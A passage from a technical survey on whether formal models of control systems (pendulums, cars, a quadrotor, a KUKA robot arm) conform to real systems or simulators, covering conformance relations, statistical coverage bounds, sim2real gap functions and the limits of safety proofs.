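Lützow and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pendulum that hangs at rest. At the first step a disturbance moves its angle to either $a$ or $-a$, and nothing disturbs it afterwards. In their equations gravity changes the velocity first and the angle one step later, so the angle is the same at steps 1 and 2. The pendulum can therefore produce the angle sequences $(a, a)$ and $(-a, -a)$.

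The set of possible angles is $\{-a, a\}$ at both steps. Someone who knew only these two sets would also have to allow the sequence $(a, -a)$. The pendulum cannot produce it, because the single disturbance would have to equal both $a$ and $-a$.

The angle of a second, hypothetical device changes sign between the two steps, so the device produces only $(a, -a)$ and $(-a, a)$. At each step it has the same possible angles as the pendulum, so the pendulum is a reachset-conformant model of it. A proof that the pendulum's angle never exceeds $2a$ therefore carries over to the device. A proof that the angle stays on the same side does not carry over, because the device's angle switches sides. Trace conformance would guarantee that this property carries over, but the pendulum is not a trace-conformant model of the device.

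This also affects ordinary safety properties when a policy reacts to what it observes. Suppose a controller can shift the angle at step 2 by an amount $u$, so that the pendulum has $y_2 = y_1 + u$ and the other device has $y_2 = -y_1 + u$. For any $u$ fixed in advance, the reachable sets still coincide. But a controller designed for the pendulum would choose $u = -y_1$, which brings the angle to zero. On the second device, the same rule gives $y_2 = -2y_1$, twice as far from the centre as at step 1. The controller therefore provably keeps the pendulum model within $a$ of the centre but can push the device outside that range.

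Reachset conformance for inputs fixed in advance is too weak for a proof that relies on how a policy responds. Trace conformance is enough if the policy acts on the outputs, because the model and the policy can then produce every sequence of inputs and outputs that the device and the policy can produce. Engineers can also connect the policy to both the model and the device and compare the two complete loops, but they have to repeat the comparison whenever the policy changes.

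Proofs about hidden states need the strictest relation between model and system. Suppose a car's outputs are its position and speed, and its state also includes the temperature of its brakes. A model could reproduce every sequence of positions and speeds even if its brakes never warmed up. A proof that the model's brakes stay below 600 °C would not carry over to the car, although the model and the car are trace-conformant.

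The strictest relation is also the easiest to check one step at a time. A state contains everything about the past that affects the future, so it is enough for the model to be able to reproduce each single step from each state the system visits. Lützow and colleagues prove that these steps combine into whole traces. Fulton and Platzer's condition for an accurately modelled environment also applies to single steps, but only for the actions that the proof permits. Researchers sometimes prove a strict relation only because it implies a weaker one that they need. *DRYVR* (2017), a method for verifying automotive systems, shows that one system's reachable set lies inside another's by proving that every trace of the first is also a trace of the second.

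Trace conformance has many names in the literature. Lützow and colleagues list several, including behavioural inclusion, language inclusion, refinement and hybrid input-output conformance. Van Osch introduced the last of these in 2006 for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden switches.

### When outputs agree only nearly

Exact containment is often too strict for two systems built separately. Approximate relations allow a limited difference between them. *Formally Verified C Code Generation from Hybrid Communicating Sequential Processes* (2024) credits Girard and Pappas with proposing approximate bisimulation in 2007, and *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007) applied the idea to control systems. An $\varepsilon$-approximate bisimulation pairs states of one system with states of the other so that the outputs of paired states differ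 by at most $\varepsilon$. Whenever either system takes a step from a paired state, the other can take a step so that their new states are also paired.

A safety proof needs this in only one direction, so that every run of the system has a run of the model within $\varepsilon$ of it. The model must then be safe with a margin. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of unsafe outputs, the proof has to establish

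$$\operatorname{dist}(y, \mathcal{U}) > \varepsilon$$

for every output $y$ that the model can reach. In the example of the toy car, if the real position may differ from the model's by 10 cm, the proof has to keep the model's car more than 10 cm from the wall. From 2 m away, with a control period of 0.5 s, the envelope then ends at −3.8 m/s instead of −4 m/s.

The difference has to stay below $\varepsilon$ for the whole run, which is much harder than keeping it small for one step. A model that is wrong by 1 cm at each step, always in the same direction, reaches the 10 cm limit after ten steps. The definition rules this out by requiring every step to end in another pair. To prove that every step does, *Towards composition of conformant systems* (2015) suggests functions similar to those engineers use to prove stability. Such a function assigns a number to each pair of states, and the proof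 shows that the number stays within a bound as both systems move.

Small differences in timing can make two practically identical runs appear far apart. Suppose the model switches from full throttle to full braking and the car does so 20 milliseconds later. In between, their accelerations differ by 10 m/s². *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) therefore lets outputs of the two systems match if they occur at most $\tau$ seconds apart and differ by at most $\varepsilon$. With $\tau$ = 0.02 s, the late switch no longer counts as a large difference in acceleration.

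A fixed obstacle needs no extra margin for the time tolerance, because if the car in the model never reaches the obstacle, a difference in timing alone can't cause a collision. A moving obstacle does need a margin. Another car crossing the road at 30 m/s travels 60 cm in 20 milliseconds, so the proof must show that the first car stays clear of everywhere the other car could be within the tolerance.

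When a system is compared with a formal model through a simulator, the tolerances add up. If the real car stays within 10 cm of the simulator and the simulator stays within 20 cm of the formal model, the car stays within 30 cm of the model. In *Towards an Approximate Conformance Relation for Hybrid I/O Automata*, Mohaqeqi and Mousavi (2016) combine van Osch's relation with the hybrid conformance of Abbas and Fainekos. They prove that the combined relation has a property of this kind, which they call semi-transitivity. This property allows engineers to prove conformance in stages.

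### What the controller can do

Containment is enough when the policy is already fixed, because the policy and the car then form a single system. When engineers prove a control envelope before training a policy, the model includes both the controller's choices and events the controller cannot influence. Such a model may let the environment do more than it can in reality, but must not do the same for the controller.

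Suppose a car's brakes deliver between 5 and 8 m/s², depending on the road, and a model lets the controller choose any deceleration in that range. Containment holds because the model includes every way the real car can brake. But a controller designed on this model may choose 8 m/s² and brake late, and on a wet road the real car then hits the obstacle, as in the highway example. That choice excludes every run of the model with weaker braking, including the one the real car follows.

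In a sound model, the controller decides only whether to brake, and the deceleration can take any value between 5 and 8 m/s². This model contains the same braking motions as the other one, but the controller cannot choose which of them occurs. The guaranteed minimum $b$ in the highway model serves the same purpose. A cautious engineer who is unsure of the numbers therefore rounds the front car's maximum braking up and the controlled car's guaranteed braking down.

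Alternating simulation expresses this asymmetry. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (2024) takes the definition from a 2009 textbook by Tabuada. The relation pairs states of the real system with states of the model. For every input the controller could choose in the model, there must be an input in the real system such that every possible real outcome is paired with some outcome in the model. Any controller that works on the model can then be turned into one that works on the real system. Approximate versions also exist. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (2022) notes that researchers mainly use approximate simulation to verify a given system, and that approximate alternating simulation is better suited to designing controllers.

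Alternating simulation allows the real input to differ from the model's, so a controller designed for the model must be translated to work on the real system. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, identify two practical difficulties with this. The translated controller may need the exact state of the real system, but sensors provide only rounded values. It may also have to contain the whole model, which can have millions of states and billions of transitions.

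Their feedback refinement relation avoids both by requiring the same input on each side. Let $x_1$ be a real state, $x_2$ a model state paired with it by the relation $Q$, $U_i$ the inputs available in each, and $F_i$ the possible next states. The conditions are

$$U_2(x_2) \subseteq U_1(x_1)$$

$$Q(F_1(x_1,u)) \subseteq F_2(x_2,u) \quad \text{for every } u \in U_2(x_2)$$

Every input available in the model must also be available in the real system, and every response of the real system to that input must be one the model allows. Reissig and colleagues trace these opposite inclusions to a common principle in component design, "accepting more inputs and generating fewer outputs".

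If the actual deceleration from pressing the brake is between 5.5 and 7 m/s², a model that allows 5 to 8 m/s² satisfies the second condition. A model that allows only 8 m/s² violates it, as did the brake command in the supplied highway simulator.

When both conditions hold, a controller designed for the model can run on the real system with only a step that rounds the measured state in between. Reissig and colleagues prove that the relation is also necessary. If every controller that fits the model can be connected this way, and the real system then does only what the model could do under the same controller, the two systems must be related by feedback refinement.

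### When the match is a matter of probability

Some models assign a probability to each possible next state. The usual measure of disagreement is then the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that the model and the system run under the same policy, and that from every state their next-step distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation. Then for $H$ steps

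$$\big|P_T(\text{failure}) - P_M(\text{failure})\big| \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^H \le H\varepsilon$$

This is because both can start in the same state and have their next states drawn jointly, so that they match as often as possible. The states then match with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ at each step, and so for all $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$. One can fail without the other only if their states differ at some step. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves the first bound and shows that it is tight, meaning that no smaller one holds in general. The bound applies to any temporal property determined by the first $H$ steps, not only to failure.

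Over long runs, the bound is useful only if the model matches the system very closely. At ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps are less than two minutes of driving. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, then $H\varepsilon$ is 1, which doesn't constrain a probability, and even the tight bound is 0.63. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.00001, the failure probabilities differ by at most 0.01. Another theorem by Bian and Abate implies that, with this $\varepsilon$, an observer who sees one complete run and has to guess whether the model or the system produced it will be right at most 50.5% of the time.

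Total variation also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. Two noiseless simulators that place a car 1 mm apart have a total variation distance of 1, the maximum. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm blurs both positions, the total variation distance is about 0.04. The two positions would have to agree to within a quarter of a micrometre to reduce it to 0.00001. For small, steady errors like this, an approximate relation with a margin is far more useful.

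The bound applies to one policy run in two environments. When the states of two models do not correspond one to one, the definition of closeness needs more care. Bian and Abate warn against a looser definition in the literature, under which the two models' probabilities of reaching some state can differ by as much as 1 after two steps, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

Expected return is more sensitive to the horizon than the probability of failure. Reinforcement-learning theorists use a result called the simulation lemma, which bounds how much one policy's expected return can differ between two environments. For rewards between 0 and 1, *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives the original bound as

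$$\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_T$ limit the one-step errors in rewards and transition probabilities, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which each later reward counts for less. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the second term multiplies the transition error by 4,950, although the return itself can never exceed 100. The horizon enters twice because a failure counts only once, whereas a run that has gone astray can lose reward at every later step.

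That paper shows that the original bound is too pessimistic because it adds up the errors at each step until they exceed the total probability of 1. The same happens with $H\varepsilon$ once it passes 1. However, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* cites recent work showing that such bounds inherently depend on the horizon, and concludes that improvements have to come from how a simulator is trained rather than from better analysis.

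A nondeterministic model avoids the growth with $H$. If the model allows every step the system takes, an invariant proved for the model holds for a drive of any length. But the theorem stops applying at the first step outside the model, even if no crash follows. If each step has a 0.00001 chance of falling outside the model, the chance of at least one such step in 1,000 can again be about 1%.

### The price of a looser model

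A looser model is easier to justify but, like the toy car's model with $T$ = 10 s, leaves fewer actions provably safe. The highway inequality shows how quickly safe actions are lost as the model loosens. Suppose again that both cars drive at 30 m/s, the rear car decides once a second and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The table gives the gap, beyond the minimum distance $L$, that the rear car needs to hold its speed for another second.

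| Guaranteed braking of the rear car | Gap needed | Time to cover the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 30 m | 1.0 s |
| 5 m/s² | 63.75 m | 2.1 s |
| 4 m/s² | 86.25 m | 2.9 s |
| 3 m/s² | 123.75 m | 4.1 s |

A guaranteed braking rate of 3 m/s² would cover worn tyres on a wet road, but a car relying on it needs a gap of more than 120 m, and in dense traffic other drivers would keep filling that gap. Overestimating the front car's braking adds less distance in this example. If the model assumes the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, every gap in the table grows by 11.25 m.

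The engineer could instead use one value for dry roads and another for wet ones. This recovers most of the lost actions on dry days, but the proof then depends on the car correctly detecting whether the road is wet. A more precise model is often less conservative but adds an assumption about the real system that somebody has to check.

The choice of relation also affects the size of a model's reachable sets, and larger sets make safety harder to prove. Lützow and colleagues fitted models for all three relations to runs of a simulated quadrotor that was 5% heavier than the nominal model assumed. The trace-conformant models had sets only 1% larger than the reachset-conformant ones and reproduced about 97% of new traces, whereas the reachset-conformant models reproduced none. On data from an industrial robot arm, the sets for these two relations were the same size. Simulation conformance required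 much larger sets. On the quadrotor, they were 1.67 times as large in each of the two output directions, which makes their area almost three times as large. For a policy that acts on outputs and a safety property about outputs, trace conformance therefore looks like the better choice, at least on these systems.

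## Can the match be established from measurements?

A conformance relation covers every behaviour of a system, but engineers can record only some of them, so any argument from recorded runs to all runs needs a further assumption. Some methods assume that future runs will statistically resemble the recorded ones, and enlarge the model until it contains the recordings. Others assume that the difference between model and system changes only gradually between nearby states, so measuring it at closely spaced states also limits it at the states in between.

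### Enlarging a model until it contains the data

ConfID, a method from Lützow and colleagues, starts from a nominal model, a set of equations without uncertainty that engineers already have from physics or an earlier fit. It keeps these equations unchanged and calculates how much uncertainty to add to them.

The engineer first lists the possible sources of deviation. For a pendulum, these are the starting angle, the starting velocity, the torque, a disturbance that shifts the angle, and noise in the angle sensor. Each source has a scaling factor that sets how large its deviations may be. ConfID has to find these five factors, written together as $\alpha$.

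ConfID then has to compute which outputs the model can reach for given factors. This is generally impossible to do exactly for a nonlinear model, so ConfID replaces the model along each planned run with a linear approximation, whose reachable sets are easy to describe. But the linear model could reach a measured point that the nonlinear model misses by, say, 2 mm, and the nonlinear model would then fail to contain the data. ConfID therefore bounds the approximation error and gives the nonlinear model enough extra uncertainty to compensate for it.

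The next stage turns each recording into constraints. Suppose a car brakes from 30 m/s and its nominal model assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s², so the model predicts 24 m/s after one second and 18 m/s after two. The speedometer reads 24.5 and 19 m/s. Brakes weaker by 0.5 m/s² would explain both readings, whereas sensor noise alone would have to reach 1 m/s. The scaling factors must be large enough to permit at least one such explanation for every recording. Trace conformance requires a single set of deviations to explain the whole run, while reachset conformance allows a different explanation for each reading.

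Many choices of $\alpha$ satisfy these constraints, and ConfID picks the one with the smallest reachable sets. The result is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably:

$$\min_{\alpha,\,\beta}\ c\cdot\alpha \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\beta^{(m)}| \le H\alpha, \quad d^{(m)} = A^{(m)}\beta^{(m)} \quad \text{for every test case } m$$

Here $d^{(m)}$ is the difference between the recording and the nominal prediction, and $\beta^{(m)}$ is the set of deviations that explains it. The matrix $A^{(m)}$ describes how deviations affect the outputs, and $H$ applies the limits in $\alpha$ at every time step. The weights $c$ measure how strongly each factor enlarges the reachable sets.

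If the model allows noise in every output, the program always has a solution for reachset and trace conformance, because enough noise can explain any recording. A bad nominal model therefore makes ConfID return large uncertainty sets instead of failing, and the engineer discovers the problem when the safety proof fails or permits hardly any actions.

### What 500 recordings guarantee

The fitted model contains every recording by construction. What matters for safety is its coverage, the probability that it can also reproduce a new test case. For $n$ recorded test cases and $d$ scaling factors, Lützow and colleagues prove that the expected coverage is at least

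$$1 - \frac{d}{n+1}$$

With five factors and 500 recordings of the pendulum, this is 1 − 5/501, or about 0.990.

The formula follows from a symmetry argument. Suppose we solve the linear program for the 500 old test cases and the new one together. Because the program has five unknown factors, at most five of the 501 cases determine the solution, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. If the new case is not one of the five, the model fitted to the 500 old cases is the same as the model fitted to all 501, so it reproduces the new case. All 501 cases arose in the same way, so the chance that the new one is among the five is at most 5/501.

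The expected coverage is an average over all the data sets that the engineers might have collected, and a particular set could be unlucky. A second bound deals with this:

$$P(\text{coverage} \ge 1-\varepsilon) \ \ge\ 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}$$

For the same pendulum, it gives coverage of at least 0.95 with confidence above $1 - 10^{-6}$. Raising the coverage to 0.98 at that confidence takes about 1,160 recordings.

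The two bounds come from scenario theory, which studies optimisation problems built from random samples. They require no knowledge of how the disturbances are distributed, but the test cases must be drawn independently from the distribution in which the model will later be used, and the linear program must have a unique solution that a few test cases determine. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* also bounds expected coverage, using the numbers of fitted parameters and test cases. It assumes that the test cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability.

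A coverage of 0.99 is still far from the inclusion that a safety theorem needs. In the pendulum experiments, a test case lasts half a second (ten steps of 0.05 s), so a minute of operation contains 120 such periods. If each period had a 1% chance of falling outside the model, an average of 1.2 per minute would do so. If the periods were also independent, the whole minute would stay inside the model only about 30% of the time. An engineer with five scaling factors would need about half a million recordings to guarantee an expected failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000 test cases.

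### Tests on a pendulum, a quadrotor and a robot arm

Lützow and colleagues checked the bounds on a simulated pendulum that was 5% longer than its nominal model assumed. They fitted models to between 50 and 200 recordings, using 200 random data sets for each size and each of the three conformance relations, and tested every model on 1,000 new cases. Average coverage was always above the guaranteed expected value. Only 5 of the 2,400 models fell below the bound that should hold with 99% confidence, a level that allows for up to 24. The bounds were pessimistic because each model usually depended on only two or three recordings, fewer than the theory allows for.

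The linearisation error mattered in tests on a simulated quadrotor. Under simulation conformance without compensation for this error, the fitted model reproduced about 90% of new cases when disturbances were small but only 70% when they were sixteen times larger. With compensation, it reproduced about 96%, but its reachable sets were 7% to 30% larger.

The paper also compares ConfID with two simpler procedures. One solves the same program on most of the recordings and uses the rest to rescale the result. The other, called a residual box, puts a box around the nominal model's prediction errors without considering where the deviations come from. Each method had 200 recordings, and the authors repeated the comparison 50 times. Average coverage was similar, but the simpler procedures' coverage varied more between data sets. For reachset and trace conformance on the quadrotor, ConfID covered at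 least 90% of new cases every time, while the rescaled version fell below 90% in up to 12 of the 50 repetitions and the residual box in up to 16. The residual box's sets were also 30% larger than ConfID's reachset-conformant ones.

Part of this advantage comes from the comparison's setup, which gave the simpler procedures the smallest number of held-out recordings that guarantees the same expected coverage, only 12 for the quadrotor. Results that depend on 12 recordings will vary a lot. A larger held-out set would probably have made them steadier, but would have left fewer recordings for fitting. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares three such statistical methods for reachable sets estimated directly from data, including fitting to all the data and calibrating on a separate part.

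The data for the third system came from a real industrial robot arm with six joints, the KUKA KR300 R2500. With a separate factor for each source of uncertainty, $d$ would have been at least 24, and 200 recordings would have guaranteed an expected coverage of only about 0.88. The authors therefore let some sources share a factor, which reduced $d$ to 7 for reachset and trace conformance and raised the guaranteed coverage to 0.97. The trace-conformant models reproduced about 98% of new cases.

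Those new cases closely resembled the old ones because each was a half-second section from the same 34 recorded trajectories used for fitting. The experiment therefore supports the theorem for real measurements but doesn't show how well the model covers motions the arm had not performed before. The arm's friction also changes very steeply near zero velocity, which made the bound on the linearisation error grow without limit over several steps for some models.

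### Measuring the gap at every state and input

Before asking what happens over whole runs, engineers can compare a model and a system over one short step. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this on hardware. They picked states and commands at random, let the robot carry out each command, and recorded how far its position and heading ended up from the model's prediction. The largest difference in $N$ samples became the measured gap. For any $\varepsilon$, a further sample from the same distribution exceeds this gap with probability at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence

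$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N$$

This is the confidence bound above with $d = 1$, since only one number is fitted. With 300 samples, it gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of further steps exceed the gap.

One of their robots was a four-legged walker, which they modelled as a unicycle, a point that moves forwards and turns. They compared the walker with the model every tenth of a second to measure the gap between them. They then added random disturbances to the unicycle model, up to the size of that gap, tested a controller on it in simulation, and moved the controller to the robot without further tuning. It steered the walker around obstacles about as well as in simulation. But they drew the simulated disturbances evenly from all directions, so the disturbances tended to cancel out. A real robot that always drifts to the left can have the same largest error per step and end up much further off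 course.

A single number also treats every state alike. If the model is accurate at low speed and poor at high speed, the controller has to allow for the high-speed error even when the robot is crawling. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, replaced the number with a simulation-gap function $\gamma(x,u)$, which bounds the difference between a mathematical model $f$ and a simulator $\hat f$ after one step from state $x$ with input $u$. For each component $i$ of the state,

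$$|\hat f_i(x,u) - f_i(x,u)| \le \gamma_i(x,u)$$

The bound has to hold at infinitely many states, but the simulator can be run from only finitely many. Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a quantity can change as the state changes, allow the engineer to extend a bound from sampled states to the others. The engineer samples the region so that every state lies within a distance $r$ of a sample, measures the difference at each sample, and fits a function that lies above all the measurements. If the true difference changes by at most $L_1$ per unit of distance and the fitted function by at most $L_2$, adding $(L_1 + L_2)\,r$ to the fitted function gives a bound that holds everywhere in the region.

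For example, suppose the simulator for the toy car from the beginning includes a slightly uneven floor that the model ignores. An engineer tests starting positions every 20 cm along the line and, for every velocity the controller may choose, compares the next positions that the simulator and the model predict. These never differ by more than 8 cm. Every position on the line is within 10 cm of a tested one, so if the difference changes by at most 2 cm for every 10 cm of travel, it cannot exceed 8 + 2 = 10 cm anywhere. The fitted function is the constant 8 cm, so $L_2$ is zero.

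### Designing a controller against the gap

Engineers can now treat the simulator as the model plus a disturbance $w_k$ that lies within the bound:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k) + w_k, \qquad |w_{k,i}| \le \gamma_i(x_k,u_k) \ \text{ for each component } i$$

Control engineers have many methods for designing controllers that work for every disturbance in a known range. After 0.5 s, the toy car may be up to 10 cm closer to the wall than the model predicts, so the controller must keep $p + Tv$ above 10 cm. At 5 cm from the wall, standing still no longer passes this check, because the disturbance could carry the car 10 cm forwards. The car must instead back away at more than 0.1 m/s.

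Sangeerth and colleagues used SCOTS, which divides the state space into small cells and searches for a controller that works despite the disturbance. It relies on the feedback refinement relations of Reissig and colleagues. They first tested a pendulum in the PyBullet simulator, where its angle had to stay between 0 and 0.2 radians. A controller designed on the mathematical model alone let the angle leave this range, while one designed with the gap function kept it inside. The second controller worked from a smaller set of starting states, as is usual with a looser model. In the Gazebo simulator, a wheeled robot called TurtleBot hit an obstacle with a controller of the first kind and reached its target with one of the second kind.

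Finer sampling tightens the bound. When the pendulum's sampling radius fell from 0.011 to 0.0022, the largest value of the bound on the angle fell from 0.017 to 0.0048 radians. Even the smaller value is nearly twice the most the angle can change in one 5-millisecond step, which is 0.0025 radians because the pendulum's velocity must stay below 0.5 radians per second. A disturbance of 0.0048 radians per step, always in the same direction, would push the pendulum out of the permitted range within about half a second, whatever the controller did.

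The TurtleBot has the same problem. It can drive at most 1 cm per time step, while the published bound on its position error is about 6 cm per step. No controller can guarantee that the robot reaches its target against a worst-case disturbance of that size. The paper omits the details of the controller's design for lack of space, so it is unclear which disturbance bound the software used. The simulated runs are still good evidence that allowing for the gap helps, but the guarantee does not follow from the published numbers.

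The fitted function also depends on the formula the engineer chooses for it, such as a polynomial, and a poor choice makes the bound needlessly loose. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) uses a neural network instead. For a robot with Mecanum wheels, which can move sideways, the fitted gaps in the two directions were at most 0.11 and 0.08 m. The extra term for states between the samples was about 0.2 m, larger than either gap. Most of that term came from the network, whose output was allowed to change by up to 10 per unit of distance. A more flexible function can follow the measurements more closely but may also change more between them. Collecting the data and training took about a day and a half.

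### When the difference jumps between samples

The papers describe the gap functions as formal guarantees, and the 2024 paper uses the phrase "100% correctness guarantees". These guarantees depend on a Lipschitz constant that is unknown in advance. The papers estimate it from how steeply the difference changes between samples.

An estimate of this kind can be too low. Suppose a strip of ice 10 cm wide lies on the toy car's line between two sampled positions. The real difference on the ice might be 50 cm, but the difference at every sampled position is 8 cm or less, and the slopes between neighbouring samples are small. The calculation gives a bound of 10 cm, which is too low by a factor of five. Finer sampling would find this strip but might miss a narrower one.

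When machines touch things, their motion often changes abruptly, for example when a wheel starts to slip or a gripper makes contact with an object. A difference that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant. Engineers can sometimes derive a constant from physics or from the simulator's source code, and the bound then holds as the theorem claims. If they estimate the constant from samples, the bound is also a statistical statement, and it is less precise than ConfID's because it has no stated probability of failure.

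Randomness is another difficulty. In 2026, Sangeerth and colleagues ran their 2024 TurtleBot controller 1,000 times from the same starting position. It collided with an obstacle in 44 of the runs because Gazebo adds random variation, which the earlier method assumed was absent. Their new version of the method repeats each measurement 1,000 times, bounds the difference between the model's prediction and the average simulated outcome, and adds an allowance for the error in that average. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

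The paper gives a 95.95% guarantee for this controller, but it covers the average trajectory, which can be safe even when individual runs are not. A robot that passes 30 cm to the left of an obstacle on average, but strays by 40 cm in some runs, will sometimes hit the obstacle. The method also bounds the average outcome of one step from a known state, which does not determine the average after many steps. For example, a robot whose heading is equally likely to be half a radian to the left or right advances on average only 88% as far as one that drives straight ahead, although their average headings are the same.

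The percentage also has a weakness, because the paper bounds the error for each combination of state and input separately. It does this with Chebyshev's inequality, a general limit on how far an average is likely to be from its true value. For one of the position coordinates, the paper allows a 0.28% chance of failure. The robot has 441 possible inputs, so this permits more than one failure on average at a single state. A claim about all states and inputs together needs a much smaller chance of failure for each combination. Under Chebyshev's inequality, making that chance a thousand times smaller takes a thousand times as many repeated measurements. The inequality also needs a limit on the variance of the simulated outcomes, which the paper estimates from data, leaving other ways of obtaining it to future work.

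### A new policy changes the data

ConfID's guarantee applies to test cases drawn from the same distribution as the recordings. Lützow and colleagues note that it does not cover changed operating conditions. Training a policy readily changes those conditions, because the policy determines which states the system visits.

Suppose engineers record 500 stops by careful drivers who brake gently and seldom. The brakes stay cool and always deliver at least 6 m/s², and the fitted model covers 99% of such stops. A policy trained on this model learns to brake late and hard, because braking in the model is always at least that strong. After a few minutes the brakes are hot and deliver only 5 m/s². The coverage theorem still holds, but only for stops like those the careful drivers made.

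In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) describe a circular problem. The controller depends on the bound for the model's error, but it also determines where the system goes, which in turn determines the error. They study bounds from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sorts the errors from past runs and uses a value near the largest as the limit for the next run. The method requires past and future runs to come from the same distribution.

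In their example, the data are safe but the resulting controller is not. A system has to keep its position $x$ at zero or above. In the model, $x' = u$, so a positive command $u$ increases $x$. In reality the effect is reversed, and $x' = -(1+x)u$. The engineers collect data with a policy that always gives the same negative command, say $u = -1$. This moves the real system away from the limit, so every run is safe.

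In 90% of one-second runs that start between 0 and 1, the model's error stays below about 6.2. A controller designed to withstand an error of 6.2 must give a command of at least 6.2 at the limit, because in the model this is enough to keep $x$ from falling. The real system instead crosses the limit at a speed of 6.2, and the model's error at that moment is about 12.3, twice the bound. Adding a safety factor would only make the controller push harder in the wrong direction.

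A model can have the wrong sign, as with the highway simulator's "brake" command, which sometimes accelerated the car. Less extreme errors arise whenever other people or machines react to the controller. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift. Data collected under a controller with no safety margin are used to set a margin, but the other agents behave differently once the controller keeps it. For example, when a car leaves a longer gap, other drivers are more likely to pull into it.

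One remedy is to train the policy, freeze it, and collect new recordings with it. The coverage theorem then applies to the frozen policy if it later runs in the same conditions. But engineers must run the policy on the real system before they have a guarantee for it, and they must collect new recordings whenever they retrain it.

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues introduced an approach to planning among other agents that instead changes the controller in small steps. After each step they collect new data and limit the next change so that the model's error cannot grow by more than a set amount. They derive the limit from how sensitive the system's path is to changes in the controller. The guarantee then holds at every step, not only at the end. The approach is better suited to controllers that depend on a single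 margin than to neural networks, whose behaviour can change a great deal in one round of training.

Other methods give weaker guarantees or need more information. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one approach recalibrates repeatedly until both the policy and the data stabilize, but does not guarantee coverage after each update. Another adjusts the bound during operation and controls only the long-run average rate of failures. A car could meet such a target and still fail many times on one icy morning. A third approach reweights old data by how much more or less likely each run is under the new policy, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these likelihoods are hard to calculate when the system has many dimensions.

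Simulation-gap functions largely avoid the problem, because they bound the difference for every state and input in a region, whichever policy leads there. That makes them a better match for a control envelope, which also has to hold for policies that nobody has trained yet. However, they can require too many samples. With ten values for each dimension, a pendulum, which has an angle and a velocity, requires 100 states, while the twelve-dimensional model of the KUKA arm requires a trillion. For systems of that size, engineers can usually obtain only the statistical guarantee, which is restricted to a particular policy or a slow sequence of updates.

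### Which system the measurements describe

All the experiments with simulation-gap functions compare a mathematical model with PyBullet or Gazebo. The three papers assume that these simulators are close to reality, and the latest leaves measurements of real systems to future work. Their results therefore concern the gap between model and simulator, although their titles include "Sim2Real". The controller also has to allow for the gap between Gazebo and the real robot, which can't be determined from measurements in Gazebo.

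Closing the model-to-simulation gap is still useful when a policy trains in the simulator, as the highway study showed. Comparing single steps might have exposed that study's faulty brake command, but only if the starting states were chosen well. The command's effect depended on the reference speed, which the formal model left out. If every sample had started with the reference speed equal to the car's actual speed, "brake" would always have slowed the car, and the comparison would have missed the fault. A method that samples only the model's states may never vary a variable that the model omits, so it can miss faults that depend on that variable.

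Measurements on hardware, such as those from Akella and colleagues' robots and the KUKA arm, avoid the need for a simulator, but the result then depends on the accuracy of the sensors. Lützow and colleagues note that with noisy data, their guarantees apply to the measured quantities, not the true ones. For the KUKA arm, they had also smoothed the measured signals. If the toy car's sensor always reads 10 cm too much, a fitted model can reproduce every recording, and a controller that provably keeps the measured distance above 5 cm can still drive the car into the wall.

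## When the model and the simulator disagree, which should change, and how?

Prebet and colleagues corrected the simulator when it disagreed with their model, because the model followed the case study's written specification. Many projects have no such document, and a specification can be wrong. The choice should depend on the deployed system, because the theorem has to cover whatever that system does. If the real car's software had also turned "brake" into a lower reference speed, the simulator would have been right about the brakes, and the model would have had to change.

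Engineers can find the first step at which the two disagree and ask whether the deployed system could take it. If it could, the model has to allow the step, and someone has to redo the proof. If it could not, as with the Euler crashes, the simulator needs correcting. When nobody knows, widening the model is the safer choice. The controller may then be permitted fewer actions, but safety is not reduced as long as the wider model allows new behavior only from the environment, not from the controller.

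A proof is a poor reason to trust the model over the simulator. KeYmaera X checks that the conclusion follows from the model, and sometimes it follows only because the model contains a mistake.

### A proof that relied on the obstacle moving

*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a car must stop before a stationary obstacle. A nominal controller, which does the ordinary driving, requests an acceleration. A safety controller either passes the request on or replaces it with full braking. KeYmaera X proves that the car never passes the obstacle, although the safety controller is faulty.

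In each round, the model first chooses the obstacle's position $x_c$. It may choose any position that leaves the car, at position $x$ and speed $v$, enough room to stop at a deceleration of $b$:

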